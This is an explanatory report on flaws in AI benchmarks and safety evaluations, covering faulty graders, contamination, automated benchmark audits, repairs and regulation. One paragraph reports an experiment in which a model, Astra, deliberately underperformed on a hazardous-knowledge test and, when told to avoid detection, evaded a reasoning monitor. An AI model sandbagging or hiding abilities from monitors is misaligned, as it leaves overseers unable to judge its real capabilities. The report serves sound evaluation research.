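| What the test measures | Score too low | Score too high |
|---|---|---|
| A dangerous ability | False reassurance. The public grader for SEC-bench Pro, a test of finding vulnerabilities, limited how high scores could go. | False alarm. Contamination may have inflated Astra's score on ExploitBench. |
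| A safeguard | Hidden progress. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, a judge model counted harmless responses as successful attacks. | False reassurance. Croce and Hein found lower robustness than developers had reported for 48 of 49 image classifiers. |

None of these four flaws is known to have changed a release decision. OpenAI used the faulty SEC-bench Pro grader for GPT-5.6 but treated the benchmark as informational, set no risk threshold for it, and has since improved the grader. The two safeguard examples come from research on attacks and defences rather than from a company's decision about a model.

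OpenAI also tracks whether a model could speed up AI research. One of its tests for this, OPQA, turned out to include problems that no model could solve under the test conditions, so models may have looked safer than they were. OpenAI dropped the test when it released GPT-5.6. It is unclear whether a sound test would have changed the classification of any earlier model.

A model can also get a low score on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI instructed Astra to do this on WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge, and its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told Astra to avoid detection, a monitor that read its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the deliberate mistakes, compared with nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. The experiment shows that Astra can hide an ability when instructed to, but not that it does so without being told.

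Comparisons between safeguards can be wrong even when the grader is accurate. OpenAI tested Astra on a fixed set of jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. It had collected them by having other models attack earlier GPT models. OpenAI notes that this puts those earlier models at a disadvantage, so Astra's lead over them probably overstates how much the safeguards improved.

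The harm from a false alarm depends on how the company responds. When OpenAI decided that Astra might be Critical in cybersecurity, it strengthened its safeguards and paused internal work that didn't meet the new requirements. These precautions may be worthwhile, but they slow legitimate work if the scores overstate the model's capability.

### Can one bad benchmark change a decision?

In its audit of SWE-Bench Pro, OpenAI says that accurate measurement matters for its decisions under the Preparedness Framework, and that flawed evaluations can misrepresent safety cases. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. OpenAI gives no example of a safety decision that the benchmark changed, and it does not list SWE-Bench Pro among the tests for AI self-improvement in the Astra system card.

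Most of the documented effects are changes to the tests themselves. OpenAI considered the flaws serious enough to withdraw its recommendation of SWE-Bench Pro, replace OPQA and improve the SEC-bench Pro grader. Any claim that flawed scores also led it to release a model too early, or to restrict one unnecessarily, would be speculation.

There is reason to doubt that they did, because companies rely on many kinds of evidence, including expert testing, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. In Astra's cybersecurity assessment, several other tests supported the same conclusion as the possibly contaminated benchmark. OpenAI also had more than one source of evidence that GPT-5.6 was below Critical. The model had failed to produce a complete working attack in an open-ended internal test on real software, and Irregular and the UK AI Security Institute had also tested it.

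A flaw also has to be large enough to move a score across a threshold. Astra's raw score on virology troubleshooting was almost 25 points above the threshold for High, so a few errors in the answer key would have made no difference. Its result on a test of debugging OpenAI's own research experiments is less certain. Astra solved 78% of the 41 tasks, below the threshold for High. With so few tasks, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 65% to 91%, so even a threshold ten points above Astra's score would fall within it.

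Several tests help less if they share a weakness. If each of four tests has a 30% chance of missing a dangerous ability, and their errors are independent, the chance that all four miss it is 0.8%. But if there is also a 10% chance of a fault that makes every test miss it, such as poor prompting, the chance that all four miss it rises to about 11%. Astra's four Critical tests in biology used different data, but the same company ran them all and set all the thresholds.

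A benchmark therefore matters most when a company uses a low score to rule out a danger and has no other evidence that could overturn the result. Judging by the published reasoning, this describes Astra's Critical assessment in biology better than its assessment in cybersecurity.

### Can outsiders reproduce the evidence?

In *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*, Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) argue that the most consequential safety claims are often the least reproducible. They say that others can obtain the code, model and test images behind a typical ImageNet result, but that when a developer concludes its model poses little systemic risk, outsiders often can't trace the method. They want NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, to require more evidence for such safety claims.

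A flawed score becomes a claim about capability or safety when researchers draw a conclusion from it. A report that a model refused 94% of the prompts on a benchmark describes a result, but concluding that the model is safe enough to release also requires a judgment about which prompts matter and how many failures are acceptable. Outsiders can't check the result or the judgment if they can't see the prompts, the grading rules or the reason for the threshold.

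Vishwarupe and colleagues cite an index that gave AI developers an average transparency score of 40 out of 100 in 2025. No major developer had adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its tests. They also discuss Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic released in April 2026 with a public technical report and independent evaluations. Even in this relatively open case, important parts of the risk report were redacted.

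The pattern they describe is plausible, but they rated the importance and reproducibility of each type of claim themselves rather than measuring them across a sample. The evidence in the database compiled by Reuel and colleagues is more mixed. Developers were the only source of results in 15.1% of cases for agentic benchmarks but only 0.8% for safety benchmarks, so public safety benchmarks seem to get more outside testing than many capability benchmarks do. The argument probably applies better to private tests of dangerous abilities, which outsiders rarely get to run.

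Developers often have good reasons to keep those tests private. Publishing a test risks contamination, and publishing some tests of dangerous abilities could also help people misuse those abilities. Vishwarupe and colleagues accept this and propose confidential review for sensitive evidence. If confidential review is impossible, they would let authors describe the result but not use it to claim that a model is below a danger threshold.

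### What governments ask of evaluations

According to Eriksson and colleagues, the EU's AI Act also relies on benchmarks to help decide which general-purpose models pose systemic risks, and to assess the accuracy and robustness of high-risk systems. Their review groups the problems with benchmarks under nine headings, including poor documentation, weak construct validity, commercial incentives and gaming.

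One model that appeared to detect collapsed lungs in X-rays had learned to recognise chest drains, which doctors use to treat the condition. When researchers removed the images with drains, its performance fell by more than 20%. A regulator who saw only the original accuracy would have had no reason to suspect that the model relied on the drains.

Eriksson and colleagues conclude that benchmarks can't yet be the only, or even the main, source of the assurances that policymakers want. They looked specifically for critical studies, so their review shows what can go wrong but not how often. They state that their views are not the official position of the European Commission.

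Current US guidance is voluntary. In January 2026 NIST, the US standards institute, published a draft guide to choosing benchmarks, running them and reporting the results, which it introduces in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. In the draft, NIST asks evaluators to give confidence intervals or standard errors and to avoid claims broader than the evidence supports, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*. NIST acknowledges that automated benchmarks can't meet every objective of an evaluation.

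NIST has since published a report describing a statistical method for estimating the uncertainty in benchmark scores, which it tried on 22 models and three benchmarks. In August 2026 it released a further draft on evaluation. According to Corporate Compliance Insights, the draft warns that a system optimised for a particular benchmark may not do as well in real use.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members include the US, the UK and the EU, has a guide for outside evaluators that builds on NIST's January draft. The network recommends comparing automatic grades with human judgments on a representative sample. But the guide doesn't cover agents, attacks on safeguards, studies of how much a model helps people, or the interpretation of results. Companies rely on all of these when they decide how dangerous a model is.

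The EU has gone further with the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which sets out how developers can meet their obligations under the AI Act. As artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains, developers can also show compliance in other ways, and the Commission's enforcement powers were due to begin on August 2, 2026.

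The Code requires model evaluations to have internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Internal validity means that the result reflects what the evaluator meant to test rather than a fault in the test, and external validity means that the result holds under real conditions. Developers must also try to bring out a model's full abilities. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) lists ways to do this, such as giving the model better tools, more computation or extra training. A framework template from the evaluation group METR (2025), based partly on the Code, adds safety margins in case a score understates the model's abilities.

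The Code also requires independent outside evaluators to assess models for systemic risk. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) says a developer is exempt if it can't find a suitable evaluator after reasonable efforts, or if its model is comparably safe to one that has already met the Code's requirements. According to the wiki article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, that comparison depends partly on benchmark scores. A benchmark that underestimated a model's dangerous abilities could therefore help exempt the model from the outside evaluation most likely to reveal the error.

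## Can audits repair benchmarks, and who checks the audits?

An outside evaluator who runs a faulty benchmark will usually repeat its errors, so someone has to check the benchmark as well as the model. Language models have made these audits cheap and find faults that human reviewers miss. But audits can also be wrong, and repairs to a benchmark often add new flaws.

### How BenchGuard checks a task

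Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Who Guards the Benchmarks?*, describe BenchGuard, a tool for auditing benchmarks in which an agent has to write and run code. It gives a language model each task's instruction, reference solution, grading script and runtime environment settings. The model checks whether the solution follows the instruction, whether the script tests what the instruction requires, and whether the environment has the necessary files and software. For each suspected fault, the model cites the conflicting lines and estimates its severity. A person then decides whether the fault is real.

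Some faults appear only when someone compares a task's instruction with its reference solution or grading script. ScienceAgentBench is a set of 102 data-analysis tasks from several sciences. In one task, the instruction told the agent to use the file `ecg_1000hz.csv`, but the reference solution read a different file, `bio_eventrelated_100hz.csv`. In another, the instruction asked for a list of drugs in SMILES, a notation for chemical structures, but the grading script looked for names such as "Foscarnet", so an agent that followed the instruction would have failed.

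BenchGuard found 12 defects in tasks that the benchmark's builders and nine subject experts had already reviewed several times. The builders confirmed all 12. This doesn't show what share of the defects BenchGuard can find, because the list of 12 came from the audit itself.

BIXBench, a set of bioinformatics tasks, provides a better test. Experts had rechecked 50 of its tasks and revised 17, and Tu and colleagues divided these revisions into 24 issues. They ran BenchGuard with five models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. Between them, the models exactly identified 20 of the 24 issues (83.3%), while the best single model, Claude Opus 4.6, identified 13 (54.2%). Phylo, which employs several of BenchGuard's developers, published the revised tasks, but Tu and colleagues state that the experts worked independently of the tool.

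The five-model audit of the 50 tasks took less than 12 minutes and cost $14.38, not including the time people spent sorting through the results. The models reported 383 findings, counting duplicates. Tu and colleagues triaged the 272 that didn't match the experts' revisions in less than an hour. They considered 24 of these to be strong candidates for real inconsistencies, or five after grouping duplicates.

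In one task, the instruction asked for all the genes whose activity differed significantly between two groups, but the reference solution excluded two samples without mentioning it. All five models detected this discrepancy, which the experts had missed. Tu and colleagues attribute such oversights to *solution fixation*, in which people who know the intended solution stop noticing choices the instruction doesn't specify.

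### An audit of 168 benchmarks

*Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) presents a similar tool, Auto Benchmark Audit. BenchGuard's main check sends a model each task in a single prompt, whereas in Auto Benchmark Audit one agent downloads the benchmark and organises its files, and another explores them with command-line tools. The same process works for exam questions and coding tasks. The auditor reads only the task in *static mode*, and in *trajectory mode* it also reads records of what agents did and how the grader scored them.

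Wang and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.7 to run the static audit on 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. The tool reported a major issue, one that makes a task unsolvable, in 25.7% of the tasks. The rate was lowest in mathematics (13.2%) and highest in safety and alignment (42.2%). About half of the issues in safety benchmarks concerned grading, including unreliable judge models.

Some of these reports are false alarms. Wang and colleagues reviewed 56 major findings by hand and judged 73% correct and 18% partly correct. If the same shares held for flagged tasks, between 19% and 23% of all tasks would have real faults, not counting faults the tool missed. The 56 findings came from 12 prominent benchmarks, so the estimate may be wrong for the others, including many of the safety benchmarks.

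Auto Benchmark Audit and BenchGuard performed about equally well when run with the same model. Auto Benchmark Audit exactly identified 15 of the 24 BIXBench issues, compared with 13 for BenchGuard, and each identified 10 of the 12 defects in ScienceAgentBench. Auto Benchmark Audit also found 14 of 21 issues that the maintainers of Terminal-Bench 2 had tried to fix without seeing the audit. These figures may overstate how many faults the tools catch, because known faults are probably easier to find.

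On average, the static audit caught only 53% of the major issues that the trajectory audit reported. Wang and colleagues see this overlap as support for the static mode, but a trajectory audit will probably still find more issues in a benchmark that has passed a static audit.

Removing the flagged tasks raised average performance on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2 by almost 10%. The increase doesn't prove the flags were correct, since removing difficult but sound tasks would also raise scores. This is a particular concern in trajectory mode, where the auditor can see which tasks the agents failed. Wang and colleagues report that the agents' failures did not account for the additional findings.

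### Repairs that add new flaws

*BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can fix the flaws an audit finds. The team's tool uses judge models to check multiple-choice questions against 19 rules from education research, such as having only one correct answer and no grammatical clues to it. The team gave three models questions from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, with a list of each question's flaws, and asked for corrected versions.

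Rewriting the questions reduced the share with at least two flaws from 97% to 64–68%, depending on the model. But it also introduced at least one new flaw in 56–68% of them, and only 26–32% of the rewritten questions had no flaws.

The same judge models counted flaws before and after the questions were rewritten, so some of the new flaws may be the judges' mistakes. If a judge wrongly flagged 3% of sound questions under each of the 19 rules, and its errors were independent, a perfect question would have a 44% chance of getting at least one false flag. People would have to check a sample of the rewritten questions to estimate how many of the new flaws are real.

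Published revisions of benchmarks also had side effects. MMLU-Pro was designed to be harder than MMLU and includes extra wrong options written by language models. According to BenchMarker, implausible wrong options became more common (from 7% to 17%), as did "wrong" options that were correct (from 10% to 22%). For example, one question asks how an element's atomic number changes after it emits certain particles. The answer is "zero", but a model added "does not change" as a wrong option. Such options make the test harder by marking correct answers as wrong.

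Moore and Diana (2026), in *AI-Enabled Quality Assurance for Multiple-Choice Assessment Items*, review 14 studies of automated checking and revision. They argue that finding a flaw, improving a question and improving what the test measures are separate achievements that each need their own evidence. In one study, a model revised 20 macroeconomics questions. Experts judged 17 of the revisions flawless, but only 14 still tested the intended content.

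In another study, four of the researchers rated revised medical questions as better than the originals, while ten outside evaluators found no significant difference overall. Unlike the outside evaluators, the researchers had calibrated their ratings with one another, so bias may not be the only explanation for the disagreement. Moore helped develop BenchMarker and co-wrote five of the 14 studies in the review.

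### Models that correct their own tests

When a model corrects a benchmark that will grade similar models, its mistakes can become part of the answer key. Suppose an auditing model changes 50 answers in a 1,000-question benchmark. Forty changes are right, and ten replace correct answers with the auditor's mistakes. A model that answers the 40 questions correctly but shares the ten mistakes gains 5 percentage points. A better model that answers all 50 correctly gains 40 questions and loses 10, for a net gain of 3 points. The revision raises the worse model's score more, but it looks like a success because both scores rise.

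Using several auditors only partly reduces this risk. Five models together identified more of the BIXBench issues than any one of them did, but Kim, Garg and colleagues found that leading models often make the same mistakes.

Circularity matters less when people can check the finding directly. Anyone can open the ScienceAgentBench task and see that the instruction and the solution name different files. Circularity matters more when the auditor prefers a different answer to a chemistry question, because people without the expertise can't tell who is right.

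Expert reviewers can also contribute knowledge that isn't in the benchmark's files. All five models missed one BIXBench issue, an ambiguous definition of "frequency ratio". They only partly identified three others, which depended on conventions in the field. An expert may know what a question was meant to test and notice when a well-written revision tests something else.

This review is most useful when the expert doesn't start from the model's conclusion. Moore and Diana recommend having reviewers judge the original and revised questions without knowing which is which. They also recommend checking questions that the models did not flag. In one study of clinical pharmacology questions, reviewers treated a question as suspect when two models gave the same answer and the key had a different one. This caught only 35% of the problem questions.

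### Five ways an audit can go wrong

Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *Auditing the Audit*, recorded the faults they found in their own audit of five safety benchmarks. They altered the questions and measured how much the scores moved. Changes in formatting or wording should have little effect, while changes to the property being tested may need a different answer. They summarised the results as a ratio:

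ratio = |Δ property| / max(|Δ format|, |Δ wording|, 0.01)

Each Δ is the average size of the change in score, and the 0.01 prevents division by zero. A high ratio suggests that the score responds more to the tested property than to superficial details. Five kinds of fault could make the ratio misleading.

Some alterations never reached the model. The researchers changed the labels of the answer options in TruthfulQA and in BBQ, a test of social bias, but the scoring program built its prompts with separate code that ignored the new labels. The prompts were therefore identical to the originals, which made the benchmarks look perfectly stable.

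The program that extracted answers also failed on many responses. It could read only 44% of a small Qwen model's responses to TruthfulQA and counted the rest as wrong. A formatting change that made the model write its answers differently could therefore change the score by changing how many the program recognised.

A third fault was scoring that didn't follow the benchmark's own rules. Each CrowS-Pairs item has two sentences, one more stereotyped than the other. The software treated the stereotyped sentence as the correct answer, so a Mistral model's score of 99% looked like excellent fairness but meant an extreme preference for stereotypes. In a version of TruthfulQA, the correct options always came first. The Qwen model scored 100% until the researchers switched to a version with one correct answer and shuffled the options.

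The researchers introduced another scoring fault while repairing the audit. Their new scorer for ToxiGen, a test of recognising toxic text, looked for two labels among the model's 50 most probable next tokens. It usually found neither and fell back on the more common label, so changes to formatting and wording appeared to have zero effect, while the effect of changing the property was 0.2. The formula turns these numbers into a ratio of 20, which looks like strong evidence that the benchmark works.

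The fourth fault affected the error bars: the software resampled the original and altered questions separately, so it no longer compared each question with its altered version. In one earlier run, the confidence interval around a ratio of 9.5 was 26.4 wide. Li, Fan and Zhuang have no controlled comparison showing how much of this width the fault caused.

Finally, the same ratio can mean different things on different benchmarks. Changing the property in TruthfulQA should change a good model's answer, but changing the demographic group in BBQ should not change a fair model's answer. The Qwen model showed no change on BBQ, which could mean the model was fair or the test wasn't working. It answered only 34% of the three-option questions correctly, about the rate expected from guessing.

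Li, Fan and Zhuang report a single case study with two small models, 200 questions per benchmark and one random seed. It shows that these faults can happen but not how often, and it leaves out kinds of fault they had not encountered. None of their ten combinations of model and benchmark passed all six quality checks, but this isn't evidence against the five benchmarks, because two of the checks were still only proposals and no combination could have passed them.

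They recommend that auditors publish a record of every fault they find, including how they found it, whether a repair caused it, and how much it changed the result. The ToxiGen fault supports this recommendation, because without such a record the final report would show only the corrected number.

### Versions, rescoring and retirement

A repaired benchmark is a different test, so it needs a new version number. If only the answer key or grader has changed, the maintainer can regrade the models' saved responses. If the questions, tools or runtime environment have changed, the maintainer has to run the models again, which may be impossible for those that are no longer available.

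Regrading also carries risks. Liu (2026), in *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, audited two public agent leaderboards, HAL and tau2-bench, using their published records. Regrading saved runs with a newer grader changed the order of one leaderboard, even though the update was correct and publicly announced. In another case, the software misread four files without any error message, and their scores fell by 59 to 82 points.

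Liu recommends keeping the grader at a fixed version and publishing a list of the verdicts that change with each update. Leaderboards should also report what share of the runs they graded. One general-purpose agent appeared to be 13 points behind a specialised one on airline customer-service tasks, but the software had graded only about half of its runs and recorded the rest as failures. Grading the remaining runs closed the gap without rerunning either agent.

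Maintainers may eventually retire a benchmark instead of repairing it, as OpenAI did with SWE-bench Verified after 18 months. Retirement prevents new misleading scores but ends comparison with older models. Old benchmarks usually stay online, and researchers continue to cite and reuse them. Benchmarks have no system like the one software developers use to warn users that a package is outdated.

### Who maintains safety benchmarks?

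For *Between Rigor and Reality*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) interviewed five developers of safety benchmarks between November 2025 and January 2026. The developers' benchmarks and research covered subjects such as mental health, bias and toxicity. Only one developer regularly updated a benchmark. The other four had not updated theirs since publication and had no plans to.

The developers knew their benchmarks would become outdated. One estimated an expiry date for each dataset, because models would soon train on it. But updates take time and money, and the developers had little reason to make them. One had planned to maintain a benchmark but gave up after hearing nothing about whether anyone used it. Another needed new mental-health data, which was hard to get.

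The interviewees from industry did not use published benchmarks for their companies' safety evaluations. They relied on internal tests, user logs, user feedback and red-teaming, which they could adapt as products changed. This may help explain why the public benchmarks received so little feedback.

Five interviews can't show how common these problems are. Li, Tang and colleagues recruited developers mainly through their own contacts and social media, and the developers may have wanted to appear competent. If so, they probably overstated how much maintenance they do, which wouldn't weaken the main finding.

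The interviews also don't settle who should pay for maintenance. Organisations with their own staff and an interest in the results have made several of the largest repairs, including Epoch AI's correction of FrontierMath and Scale AI's new version of SWE-Bench Pro. Academic developers who don't know whether anyone uses their benchmark have a weaker case for spending money on it. Li, Tang and colleagues suggest that NIST or a similar body could collect information on how people use benchmarks, and that universities and companies could agree on when to update or retire one. Neither suggestion would provide funding, though evidence of use might help developers ask for it.

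### "No leaderboard without an audit trail"

Ganhotra proposes that every leaderboard score come with a record of how people reviewed the benchmark and what they removed. The record would list the unstated requirements in the tests, describe the checks for leaked answers, and state how much uncertainty remains. Companies would have to meet the same standard for internal benchmarks. OpenAI, for example, announced GPT-5.5 with a score of 73.1% on an internal coding benchmark but didn't disclose what the benchmark contained or how anyone had checked it.

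Current benchmark papers fall well short of fully describing their evaluations. In *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, Ghaderi (2026) scored well-known papers from 0 to 1 on how complete their descriptions were. The eight papers on agent benchmarks averaged 0.38, and the four on older, static benchmarks averaged 0.66. None of the eight agent papers disclosed what it cost to run the models. Ghaderi did the scoring alone, and notes that a fully documented result can still be wrong.

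The automated part of an audit trail would be cheap. At BenchGuard's price of about 29 cents a task, five models could check the 731 public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro for about $210, although Tu and colleagues have not tested the tool on that kind of benchmark. Human review would cost far more. If each of the five engineers in OpenAI's audit spent half an hour on each of the 286 suspicious tasks, the review would take 715 hours. Requiring this much review could keep small research groups from publishing leaderboards, so it would make sense to require less for a small academic benchmark than for one that companies use to sell models.

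An audit trail could also leak the test. A published list of unstated requirements, such as the function name `get_annotation` in SWE-bench Verified, would reveal what future models need to write. Publishing the list does little extra harm when the tests are already public, but it could ruin a private benchmark.

The owner of a private benchmark could instead publish the number of items reviewed, the types of fault and the effect of each correction on the scores. Readers would still have to trust the owner, unless an outside auditor saw the items in confidence. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind pilot that uses cryptographically secure environments to build trust in proprietary benchmarks. This technology may help with part of the problem, but keeping the items secure during a test doesn't make the answer key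 correct, so someone would still have to review the items.

The second score Ganhotra wants, on a cleaner subset of the items, could also mislead if a developer chose the subset after seeing which items its model failed. The maintainer should therefore choose the subset by a fixed rule and publish the list of items. Much of this work is already done for public benchmarks. OpenAI has labels for the SWE-Bench Pro tasks it reviewed, and releasing them would let others recalculate any score for which per-task results are available.
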